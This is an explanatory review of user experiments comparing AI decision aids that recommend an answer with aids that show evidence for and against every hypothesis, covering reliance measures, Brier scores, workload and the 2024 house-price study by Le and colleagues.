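# Evidence or recommendation: user studies of two designs for AI decision support

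## The two designs and the measures used to compare them

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person information about a case and leaves the final decision to that person. A radiologist may use one to read a scan, a bank clerk to assess a loan application, or an estate agent to value a house. The usual aid shows an answer, often with reasons. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed an aid that shows evidence for and against the possible answers but does not show its own. Researchers have since run a few experiments in which people make the same decisions with one kind of aid or the other.

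The choice of design matters most to people who are accountable for their decisions. A doctor who signs a diagnosis may have to defend it to a patient or a court and explain why they ruled out the alternatives. Reasons for a single answer provide only part of that defence. Miller intended his proposal for such medium- and high-stakes decisions, when the person has time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also recommends his approach for medicine, law and critical infrastructure, even though it takes more mental effort.

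### One patient, five displays

Suppose a patient with a fever and a cough has Covid, influenza or pneumonia. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses these three diagnoses to explain its method; the clinical details here are fictional. Each possible answer is a hypothesis. For simplicity, exactly one is true in this example, although in reality Covid can cause pneumonia. The doctor has four findings: the illness began suddenly with muscle aches, the patient can still smell normally, blood oxygen is low, and the stethoscope picks up crackles over one lung. The software's answer is pneumonia, whether or not the doctor sees it.

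| Display | What the screen adds to the four findings |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | Pneumonia |
| Answer with explanation | Pneumonia. For: crackles over one lung, low oxygen. Against: sudden onset with aches |
| Explanation only | For: crackles over one lung, low oxygen. Against: sudden onset with aches. (No diagnosis appears) |
| Evidence for and against every diagnosis | Covid. For: low oxygen. Against: normal smell, crackles on one side only |
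| | Influenza. For: sudden onset with aches. Against: low oxygen, crackles |
| | Pneumonia. For: crackles over one lung, low oxygen. Against: sudden onset with aches |
| The same evidence on demand | The names of the three diagnoses, with buttons that open the evidence |

An aid with a recommending design, which Miller calls "recommendation-driven", displays its own answer, with or without an explanation. Many explanations list only the reasons for the answer, but the one in the table also includes a finding against it. The explanations in Le and colleagues' experiment could also include findings against the answer.

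The explanation-only design keeps the reasons for the diagnosis but removes its name. The doctor then has to work out which diagnosis the reasons support, and gets no information about the alternatives.

An evidence-presenting design, which researchers call "hypothesis-driven" or "evaluative AI", shows the evidence for and against every hypothesis and withholds the software's answer. In the example, only this display shows the doctor that low oxygen counts for both Covid and pneumonia, and so does little to separate them. The software can sort evidence into "for" and "against" by a simple rule. In Le and colleagues' system, a finding counts for a diagnosis if it is more probable in patients with that diagnosis than in patients with one of the others. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working web application that displays evidence for and against rival skin-cancer diagnoses.

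On-demand evidence has the same content but stays hidden until the user asks for it. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) placed the supporting and opposing evidence behind two separate buttons and logged the clicks, so a researcher can see who opened the evidence. When the evidence is always visible, a researcher cannot tell whether a participant ignored it or read it and was not persuaded.

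The boundary between the two designs is not sharp. Kornowicz gave one group a recommendation together with the evidence on both sides, and Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, let one group explore alternative interpretations alongside a recommendation. Both hybrids count as recommending designs here because the user sees the AI's answer. Explaining one answer also differs less from presenting evidence on all of them when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a person earns more than the median income, because evidence against "yes" is also evidence for "no". Users may also be able to infer an answer that the aid withholds. For example, a doctor who tallies the findings in the table will probably guess that the software favours pneumonia.

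### Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance

Accuracy is the share of cases a person gets right. It does not distinguish a person who copies the AI from one who ignores it, and both habits cause mistakes, so researchers add two rates. Overreliance covers the cases the AI gets wrong:

Overreliance = (cases in which the AI is wrong and the user gives the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases in which the AI is wrong)

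Underreliance covers the cases the AI gets right:

Underreliance = (cases in which the AI is right and the user gives a different answer) ÷ (all cases in which the AI is right)

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 12 patients with an aid that is right about 8 of them and wrong about 4.

| The doctor's diagnosis | AI right (8 cases) | AI wrong (4 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 6 | 2 |
| Different from the AI's, and correct | none possible | 1 |
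| Different from the AI's, and wrong | 2 | 1 |

Overreliance is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Underreliance is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The doctor is right about 6 + 1 = 7 patients, an accuracy of 58%. The AI alone was right about 8, or 67%, so this doctor would have done better by copying it every time, even though overreliance would then have been 100%. Low overreliance is therefore worth aiming for only if it comes from catching the AI's errors, because a person can also achieve it by rejecting advice at random.

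The two rates also affect accuracy by different amounts. If the AI is right on 8 cases and wrong on 4, a rise of ten percentage points in underreliance lowers the doctor's score by 0.8 of a case, while the same rise in overreliance lowers it by at most 0.4. Including more AI errors in a test increases the effect of overreliance on accuracy, so the test will tend to favour whichever design reduces overreliance, even if the AI would err much less often in ordinary use.

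The doctor's last wrong diagnosis in the right-hand column is an error but not overreliance, because the doctor did not follow the AI. For example, the AI may have said pneumonia and the doctor influenza, when the patient had Covid. Le and colleagues define overreliance this way in words, but their formula counts every wrong answer a participant gives when the AI is wrong. By that formula, the doctor's overreliance is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. The definition and the formula agree whenever a question has only two possible answers. Underreliance has no such ambiguity, because any answer that differs from the AI's is wrong when the AI is right.

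Other researchers use the same terms for different quantities. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found ten that judged reliance from final answers, as the formulas above do. Another ten asked participants for an answer before revealing the AI's, then counted who switched and who stayed. One formula in the review's appendix defines overreliance as the number of correct first answers that users abandoned for wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of cases in which user and AI initially disagreed. This comes closer to measuring the AI's influence than final answers do, because a person may make the same mistake as the AI independently. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred from cases where the first answer already matches the AI's. Reliance is even harder to measure with an aid that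 presents evidence, because it gives the user no answer to switch to. Le and colleagues speak of "agreement" with the AI's prediction in the groups that never saw it.

### The Brier score

A doctor who is almost certain of pneumonia and one who barely prefers it to Covid give the same diagnosis, and accuracy treats them alike. Many experiments therefore ask for a probability and compute a Brier score, after Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who was concerned with weather forecasts. For N cases,

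Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the person states in case i, as a number between 0 and 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the stated event turns out true and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. Always stating 50% gives a score of 0.25, whatever the outcomes.

If the doctor in the example stated 80% confidence in all 12 diagnoses, 7 right and 5 wrong, the score would be (7 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) ÷ 12 = 0.29. At 60% confidence, the same diagnoses would score 0.24, which is better because 60% is closer to the doctor's actual accuracy of 58%. So a design can improve the Brier score by producing more correct answers or by making people less sure of their wrong ones, and a researcher also needs the accuracy figure to know which happened. Because the score squares the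 errors, people get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. This makes it a sensible basis for bonus payments, and Kornowicz used it for that.

Scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. Kornowicz scored the probability of one event, an income above the median. Le and colleagues had participants divide 100 points among three answers, and scored the confidence in the chosen answer against whether that answer was right. A participant who knows nothing, splits the points evenly and picks at random will score about 0.22 on average on the three-way task, compared with 0.25 for the equivalent on a yes-or-no question.

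Benk and Miller separately measure how well people distinguish yes cases from no cases (sensitivity) and how much evidence they require before answering yes (the decision criterion).

### Decision time and workload

Decision time is the simplest of the measures. The researcher times participants as they work and reports an average per case or for the whole task. The result is harder to interpret, because participants may spend extra seconds weighing the evidence or deciphering a crowded screen. Kornowicz observed when he set out his predictions that on-demand evidence can either shorten or lengthen decision time, because users may save time by not pressing the buttons but need time to decide whether to press them.

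Workload is the mental effort people report. Most researchers measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Participants rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and their own performance. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes the original procedure, in which participants also compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that better fits their idea of workload. A scale's weight is the number of times a participant chose it, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, called the "Raw TLX". Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions, with mixed results, and concluded that researchers could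 use either.

NASA describes the questionnaire as the gold standard for subjective workload, but Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) question this in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (HCI is human-computer interaction, the field of most of these experiments). They found no agreed definition of mental workload, and their own experiment gave little evidence that NASA-TLX agrees with a rival questionnaire or detects the differences that matter to HCI researchers. A plain average over its six scales also dilutes a difference that appears only in mental demand, and one of those scales, physical demand, barely applies to reading case files at a desk. A null result on NASA-TLX is therefore weak evidence that two designs are equally tiring.

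### Random assignment, comparison and control

A participant's experimental condition is the version of the aid they receive. Researchers assign conditions at random because, if doctors chose their own, the careful ones might all pick the evidence display and make it look better than it is. With random assignment, the groups differ in skill and diligence only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. Researchers call a difference in results statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one at least that large, by convention less than one time in twenty. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not establish that two designs work equally well.

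In a between-subjects experiment, each participant uses one design, and the researcher compares the groups. Kornowicz used this method, as did Le and colleagues. In a within-subjects experiment, each participant uses several designs. For example, a doctor might diagnose six patients with a recommendation and six others with the evidence display, and the researcher would compare the doctor's results under the two designs. Differences in skill between participants then don't distort the comparison, so the experiment needs fewer people, which is a major advantage when the participants are busy specialists.

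A drawback of having each participant use both designs is carry-over, where using the first design affects how they use the second. A doctor who has just spent half an hour with evidence on three diagnoses may keep looking for alternatives after the display goes back to showing one answer. Hart describes a similar problem with workload ratings, which can shift depending on what the person did immediately before. Researchers usually vary the order of the designs between participants. This balances out the effects of practice and fatigue, but participants still remember what they saw in the first design.

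A control group works through the same cases without AI help. Without one, an experiment can show which of two designs works better, but not whether either is better than no AI help. The doctor in the example reached 58% with the aid. If similar doctors reach 65% unaided, the aid did harm; if they reach 45%, it helped considerably. Kornowicz included such a group, as did Benk and Miller, while Le and colleagues provided some AI assistance in all three of their conditions. A control group also supplies a baseline for overreliance, because some unaided doctors will make the same wrong diagnosis of pneumonia as the AI when a case is misleading. If they do so in one of the four cases the AI gets wrong, the baseline is 25%, and the AI's influence accounts for only about half of a 50% overreliance rate among the aided doctors.

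## Why researchers proposed withholding the recommendation, 2021 to 2023

By 2020 the usual remedy for overreliance was to explain the AI's answer. A person who can see the reasons for an answer should be able to notice when those reasons are bad. Several experiments seemed to confirm this, because people who saw explained recommendations made better decisions than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people, even when the people had its help. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, whether or not it helps them catch its mistakes.

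### Explanations and the AI's wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online participants. Each participant either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

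On the beer reviews, participants were 82% accurate on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

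The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants came to discount the AI after seeing it make obvious errors.

In some conditions the software explained its two most likely answers but still recommended one. In a pilot study, this did less damage than a one-sided explanation when the AI was wrong, but it also helped less when the AI was right. The paper ends with several ideas for redesign, including summarising the best evidence for every option without making a prediction. Bansal and colleagues warned that users might then lose the speed that a recommendation offers.

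Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern, including with explanations written by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Written explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not make them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement came when the AI was wrong.

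In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Adding written reasons to the AI's answer raised overreliance, lowered underreliance and left accuracy about the same, while the time per case rose from roughly six seconds to eleven. When the AI was wrong, most of the increase in people repeating its mistake came from seeing the answer itself. Lay people made the same mistake 54% of the time without AI help, 76% with the answer alone and 80% with the answer and written reasons. For tutors, the figures were 52%, 66% and 75%.

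Expertise may change how explanations affect accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran skin-diagnosis experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but helped experienced physicians in both cases. Both groups did worse on the AI's errors if they saw its suggestion first. Expertise does not always help, however. Chen and colleagues found that tutors often overrode correct advice and were less accurate than lay people.

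Explanations sometimes help people catch an AI's errors. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In one, people sorted legitimate emails from fraudulent ones with software that listed the features it had detected, such as time pressure or a request to reply. When the software was wrong, people who saw this list were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the software's answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. In the other experiment, a similar display for bird photographs did not significantly improve people's accuracy when the software was wrong.

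### Delaying the answer

If people do not examine explanations, a designer can try to make them think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) took this idea from medicine, where cognitive forcing functions such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. The theory is that analysing each recommendation takes effort, so people rarely do it and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is.

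The experiment used data from 199 online participants. Each saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. Both choices came from lists of about ten ingredients. The researchers simulated an AI that identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its answer and explanation immediately. The forcing designs also recommended an answer, but made participants wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first.

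The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Answer shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong choice as the AI (overreliance) | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people using them still did far worse than people with no AI on the cases the AI got wrong. For the whole decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, not a significant difference.

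Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The averages in the table suggest that participants became more willing to reject the AI's recommendations, including some correct ones. Their accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of cases the AI got wrong, which alone should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. They therefore probably lost about five points on the cases the AI got right, which means underreliance rose from roughly 28% to 33%. This calculation is approximate because the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted.

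Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but did not find the task itself more difficult. On cases the AI got wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. With the forcing designs, overreliance in choosing the ingredient to remove fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others it fell less, from 50% to 37%, and the change was not significant.

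### Removing the answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) looked for direct evidence that people were thinking about explanations. They measured learning, reasoning that people can't learn from an explanation they haven't processed.

Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient. The questions covered eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, with three questions on each. The first question tested what the participant already knew, the second sometimes came with help from an AI, and the third tested what the participant had learned. The researchers scored improvement as a share of the improvement possible:

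Learning = (accuracy on the third question − accuracy on the first) ÷ (1 − accuracy on the first)

For example, a rise from 40% to 60% scores 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33. If accuracy fell, the researchers divided the drop by the starting accuracy instead. They used the same formula on the second question to measure the immediate benefit of the help. As a baseline for learning, each participant also answered some questions without AI and was told only whether the answer was correct.

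| Help from the AI | Participants | Immediate benefit | Learning | Baseline learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Participant's own choice, then answer and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate decisions, but only the explanation-only design produced significantly more learning than the baseline. A replication with 270 people gave the same result. Making people choose first produced no extra learning, although it was one of the techniques that had reduced overreliance on the meal task. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that choosing first may work by making people reflect on what they already know, without making them combine that knowledge with what the AI tells them.

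This is good evidence that hiding the answer makes people read the explanation. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people would catch a mistake. An explanation for a wrong answer might mislead people even with the answer hidden, especially when a single fact points to one of two meals. The comparison between the three kinds of help is also indirect, because they were tested in separate experiments with differently recruited participants.

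### Miller's argument

Miller concluded that cognitive forcing, which delays or hides the answer, did not go far enough because the software still explained only one option. His paper, published in conference proceedings in June 2023, compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what you should do and then justifies it. Miller likens cognitive forcing to Bluster pausing before he speaks. Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you the evidence for and against it.

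The argument starts with the user's lack of control, because an aid that recommends an option also determines which option the user gets information about. If a doctor suspects influenza and the aid recommends pneumonia, the doctor can examine the case for pneumonia but gets no help with influenza. Some explanations do cover why the aid recommended pneumonia rather than influenza, but they give only the reasons against influenza, and they don't help a doctor who wants to compare influenza with Covid. Miller calls this kind of explanation persuasive because it only justifies the answer the software has already given.

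Miller also argues that recommendations do not fit the way people make such decisions. He draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something unexpected, thinks of possible causes, judges how plausible each one is, and settles on the best for the time being. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found a similar process in experts, who use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence on each. A doctor who is given a recommendation has to work out what explains the software's output rather than what explains the patient's symptoms.

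Miller gives evidence against a hypothesis a special role. He cites J. W. Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller therefore wants the user's intuition to supply hypotheses and the software to help test them. He thinks designers risk suppressing that intuition when they try to force slow, analytical thinking.

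The proposed remedy for these two complaints is to let the user pick a hypothesis, see the evidence for and against it, and then move on to another hypothesis or decide. In Miller's example, software for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without showing which is most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The software still has some influence because it narrows the list, and if it removes the true diagnosis, the doctor may never consider that diagnosis. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal method that ranks hypotheses by the strength of the arguments for and against them and lets users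 challenge each argument.

### What the proposal predicts

Miller's paper contains no experiment, but it makes claims that others can test.

| Measure | Prediction, compared with a recommending design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher | Users can apply their own expertise and compare the options |
| Overreliance | Lower | There is no recommendation to follow |
| Underreliance | Lower | There is no recommendation to reject |
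| Brier score | No explicit prediction | Miller expects people to judge the software's reliability better, which is different from judging their own |
| Decision time | No firm prediction | Exploring takes time, but narrowing the options can save some |
| Workload | Higher | Users have more information to consider |

The prediction about underreliance is the most doubtful. People who cannot see the AI's answer cannot copy it when it is right. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, just delaying the answer seems to have made people miss more of the AI's correct advice. Miller's proposal can lower underreliance only if the evidence leads people to the right answer more reliably than a recommendation would.

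He finds it hard to imagine his approach reducing mental effort, and he expects users to like it less. Narrowing the options could, however, make the task easier than having no help. At one of his talks, all but three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Prudence to Bluster. But they were choosing between hypothetical friends, and people may feel differently when they have to do the extra work themselves.

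Miller also raises the most obvious objection, that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too. He answers that they will be looking for evidence on their own hypotheses anyway, and that they control what they see. This is plausible for an expert who already has hypotheses, but less so for someone who has none and would welcome an answer.

Miller's proposal assumes that decisions are infrequent and have at least medium stakes. He accepts that recommendations may work better when time is short or an organisation has to make decisions in bulk. Yet he notes that much of the evidence that people ignore explanations came from members of the public making low-stakes decisions. The first test of his proposal, by Le and colleagues, was about house prices. Studies in which doctors saw competing explanations for rival diagnoses came later.

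## House prices: the first controlled comparison, 2024

Le, Miller and two colleagues tested Miller's proposal by asking people to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, belonged in a low, medium or high price band. They presented the results at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. As far as they knew, theirs was the first controlled comparison of Miller's design with a recommendation and with the explanation-only design of Gajos and Mamykina.

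The researchers wanted a task that people would find difficult without help but that needed no specialist knowledge. They chose house prices because many people have to judge them at some point. Participants saw six facts about each house: its construction quality on a ten-point scale, its age, a location score from one to four, the quality of the kitchen, the fireplaces, and whether it had central air conditioning. The researchers told participants that the first three mattered most because an owner cannot easily change them. Participants then divided 100 points among the three price bands, and the band with the most points counted as their answer.

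The task was difficult because the instructions did not give the dollar cutoff between a low price and a medium one, and the six facts did not include the size of the house. Participants, who lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, had three practice houses from which to learn what counted as expensive in Ames.

The researchers built the software from data on 1,920 houses, 640 in each price band, and then picked 12 for the test. The AI was right about six of them and wrong about the other six. Within each six, it was nearly certain about three and unsure about three. The researchers measured its uncertainty by entropy:

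Uncertainty = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the AI gives to a price band, and the sum runs over all three bands. The result is close to zero when one band has nearly all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The researchers counted anything below 0.3 as low uncertainty and anything above 0.7 as high. For example, probabilities of 96%, 3% and 1% fall in the low group, and 60%, 30% and 10% in the high group. Participants did not know how certain the AI was about any house or how often it was wrong, though the instructions warned them that it made mistakes. Any design that reduces overreliance has an advantage when the AI is wrong half the time.

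The first experiment had 302 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers randomly assigned 102 of them to a recommendation with an explanation, 99 to the explanation-only design and 101 to the evidence-presenting design. Everyone received £4, and those who got at least nine houses right received another £2. Someone who copied the AI every time would have got six right and missed the bonus.

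### The weight-of-evidence display

All three groups saw bar charts of the "weight of evidence", a measure that Alvarez Melis and colleagues had adapted for explaining AI predictions from the work of the statistician I. J. Good. For one fact about a house and one price band,

Weight of evidence = log [P(fact, if the house is in this band) ÷ P(fact, if it is in one of the other two)]

The weight is positive if the fact is more common in that band than in the others, and negative if it is less common. Suppose that 60% of low-priced houses have no fireplace, compared with 30% of medium-priced and 10% of high-priced houses. These percentages are fictional. Because the three bands are the same size, the figure for "the other two" is a simple average. With natural logarithms, the weights for a house without a fireplace are:

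| Price band | No fireplace, this band | No fireplace, other two bands | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | log(60 ÷ 20) = +1.10 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | log(30 ÷ 35) = −0.15 |
| High | 10% | 45% | log(10 ÷ 45) = −1.50 |

The missing fireplace is evidence for a low price and against a high one, and makes little difference to the case for a medium one. A chart for one price band had six horizontal bars, each showing the weight of one fact. A bar was blue if the fact supported the band and red if it counted against it, and a scale showed whether the weight was large enough to be significant.

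A person can add up the bars for each band and pick the highest total, which is roughly how the software reaches its answer. Le and colleagues hoped people would improve on this by giving less weight to facts they considered unimportant. In their example, a doctor looking at an image of a skin lesion should ignore dense hair even if the software treats it as strong evidence.

One house in the study was 53 years old, with average construction, the worst location score, a poor kitchen, central air conditioning and no fireplace. The AI correctly put it in the low band. The recommendation group saw the answer "low" and the chart for the low band. The explanation-only group saw the same chart without the answer, so they did not know which band it described. The evidence group could use a menu to switch between the charts for all three bands. Most of the facts supported "low", and the evidence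 against "high" was strong.

Participants in the explanation-only group had to infer the hidden price band for each of 12 houses before they could use their chart. One of the practice houses was 58 years old, with average construction and two fireplaces, and all six bars in its chart were blue. The researchers' model answer was "medium", reached by elimination. The band could not be "high", because average construction would not support a high price. It could not be "low", because then the age of the house would have been stronger evidence and the fireplaces would have counted against it.

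The evidence group had a simpler task, but Kornowicz points out that the chart for the low band was already open when participants reached a question. He suggests this could cause anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one sees first. Participants had to use the menu to see the other two charts. Le and colleagues do not report how often they did so, so it is unclear how many compared all three bands.

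### Reliance, accuracy and time

The evidence group repeated far fewer of the AI's mistakes than the recommendation group, but also missed more of its correct answers.

| Average per participant | Recommendation with explanation | Explanation only | Evidence on every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
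| Time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The 21-percentage-point difference in overreliance is much too large to be due to chance. The seven-point rise in underreliance is also statistically significant and contradicts Miller's expectation that his approach would reduce both problems. Le and colleagues had predicted more narrowly that underreliance would be lower with evidence on every band than with an explanation alone, and this proved correct.

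Participants varied a lot around these averages. The test included only six AI errors, so a participant's overreliance could change only in steps of about 17 points. The median was 67% in both groups, but at least a quarter of the recommendation group had an overreliance of 100%, while at least three-quarters of the evidence group were at 67% or below.

Le and colleagues conclude that showing evidence on every hypothesis increases accuracy, but they base this on the Brier score and do not publish the number of correct answers. That number can be estimated from the reliance rates. The paper's formula for overreliance counts every wrong answer on a house the AI got wrong, so the remaining answers on those houses must be correct.

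| Estimated correct answers | AI right (6 houses) | AI wrong (6 houses) | All 12 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Explanation only | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Evidence on every band | 4.5 | 2.8 | 7.3 |

If the researchers instead counted only answers that matched the AI's, as their written definition implies, the figures for houses the AI got wrong are upper limits.

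By this estimate, both groups gained about 1.2 houses from having the answer hidden when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the explanation-only group lost 1.4 houses, more than it had gained, while the evidence group lost only 0.4. Information about the alternatives seems to have let people reach most of the correct answers they could no longer copy. This is the study's best result for Miller's design because it separates the effect of showing evidence on every hypothesis from the effect of only withholding a recommendation.

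The evidence group's Brier score was significantly better than the other two groups' scores, but all three groups did worse than someone who always states 50% confidence. Le and colleagues do not make this comparison, which was calculated separately from their published figures. Their formula uses a participant's confidence in the chosen answer, so a constant 50% scores 0.25 however many answers are right. Any participant could have got this score by giving 50 points to one band and 25 to each of the others. The median scores were also worse than 0.25, though the evidence group's was close, at 0.252.

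The likely reason is overconfidence. The recommendation group was right an estimated 54% of the time. A person with that accuracy would score about 0.25 by stating 54% confidence and 0.29 by stating 75%, and the group scored 0.290. Participants had no financial reason to state their confidence carefully, since the bonus depended only on the number of correct answers.

The evidence group's better Brier score could come entirely from its extra correct answers. At a constant confidence of 75%, an increase from 6.5 to 7.3 correct answers would lower the score by about 0.035, more than the actual difference of 0.023. Le and colleagues interpret the better score as a sign that the display made people confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Checking whether the evidence group also judged their own reliability better would require their average confidence on right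 and wrong answers separately, which the paper does not report.

The researchers had predicted that the evidence group would finish fastest, but found no difference. The median times were even closer than the averages, at 15 to 16 minutes in every group. Le and colleagues infer that evidence on every hypothesis takes no longer to use, but the data support only a weaker claim. Individual times varied so much, from under four minutes to more than an hour and a half, that the true average for the evidence group could be roughly two and a half minutes longer or shorter than for the recommendation group.

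After the last house, participants rated the aid and the task on scales from 0 to 10. The explanation-only group gave significantly worse ratings on every measure: sense of control, wanting to use the aid often, difficulty of the task, complexity of the aid, and trust. The recommendation and evidence groups did not differ significantly on any of them. Miller had expected his approach to demand more effort and be less popular, but the ratings showed neither. However, the study measured mental demand with a single statement, "I found this task difficult", rather than the NASA-TLX. Le and colleagues also note that each participant had used only one version of the aid and had nothing to compare it with.

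### The reasons participants gave

The first experiment could not show how people reached their answers, so Le and colleagues ran a second one with 95 new participants, who judged the same 12 houses and wrote a reason for each choice. They had not asked for reasons in the first experiment because explaining a decision makes people think harder about it, which might have changed the results. They discarded 109 poor responses and classified the remaining 1,031 by whether the participant had relied on the software's evidence, their own reading of the six facts, or both.

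People in the recommendation group often used the facts to check the AI. One wrote, "Here, I believe the decision aid is mistaken", explaining that the house was very old and the software seemed to have overlooked this. Another lowered their estimate because of a poor location. Designers hope for this kind of checking when they add an explanation to a recommendation. But the participants saw the evidence for only one price band, so they could not tell whether another band had almost as much support.

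The explanation-only group mostly ignored the charts and worked from the facts. Le and colleagues attribute this to the effort of working out which price band a chart was about. Hiding the answer had worked better for Gajos and Mamykina, but their explanation was a nutrition fact about one of two meals, which is much easier to connect to an answer than six unlabelled bars about a house. The poor results of the explanation-only group may therefore be due more to this particular kind of explanation than to hiding answers in general.

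The evidence group cited the software's evidence more often than either other group on ten of the 12 houses. Some of its members also recognised when the evidence was inconclusive. For one house, the charts for "low" and "medium" both mixed supporting and opposing bars, including for the three most important facts. One participant wrote that both answers were possible and chose "medium" because its bars were more balanced. Another chose "medium" because the age of the house was strong evidence against a low price. On a different house, a participant torn between "medium" and "high" gave the evidence against "high" less weight because it came only from the kitchen and the fireplaces.

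Such comments are a good sign, since a recommendation would have hidden the fact that two bands were closely matched. The comparison of how often people used the evidence is harder to interpret, because the evidence group had three charts to write about and the others had one. The researchers also had no category for people who accepted the AI's answer, so they had to put participants in the recommendation group who did that into one of the two existing categories.

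People can use the evidence more without thinking more independently. Miller wanted people to start from their own hypotheses and use the software to test them. Le and colleagues report that the evidence group concentrated more on the software's evidence than on their own background knowledge, which helps if the evidence is good.

### When the evidence is misleading

For one house, all six facts supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant chose "medium", but the house belonged in the high band.

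Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence" and leave the problem to future work. It is a basic weakness of the design, because the evidence and the recommendation come from the same model. If the model has learned something false about house prices, or lacks an important fact, hiding its recommendation still leaves the error in the blue and red bars that the user sees.

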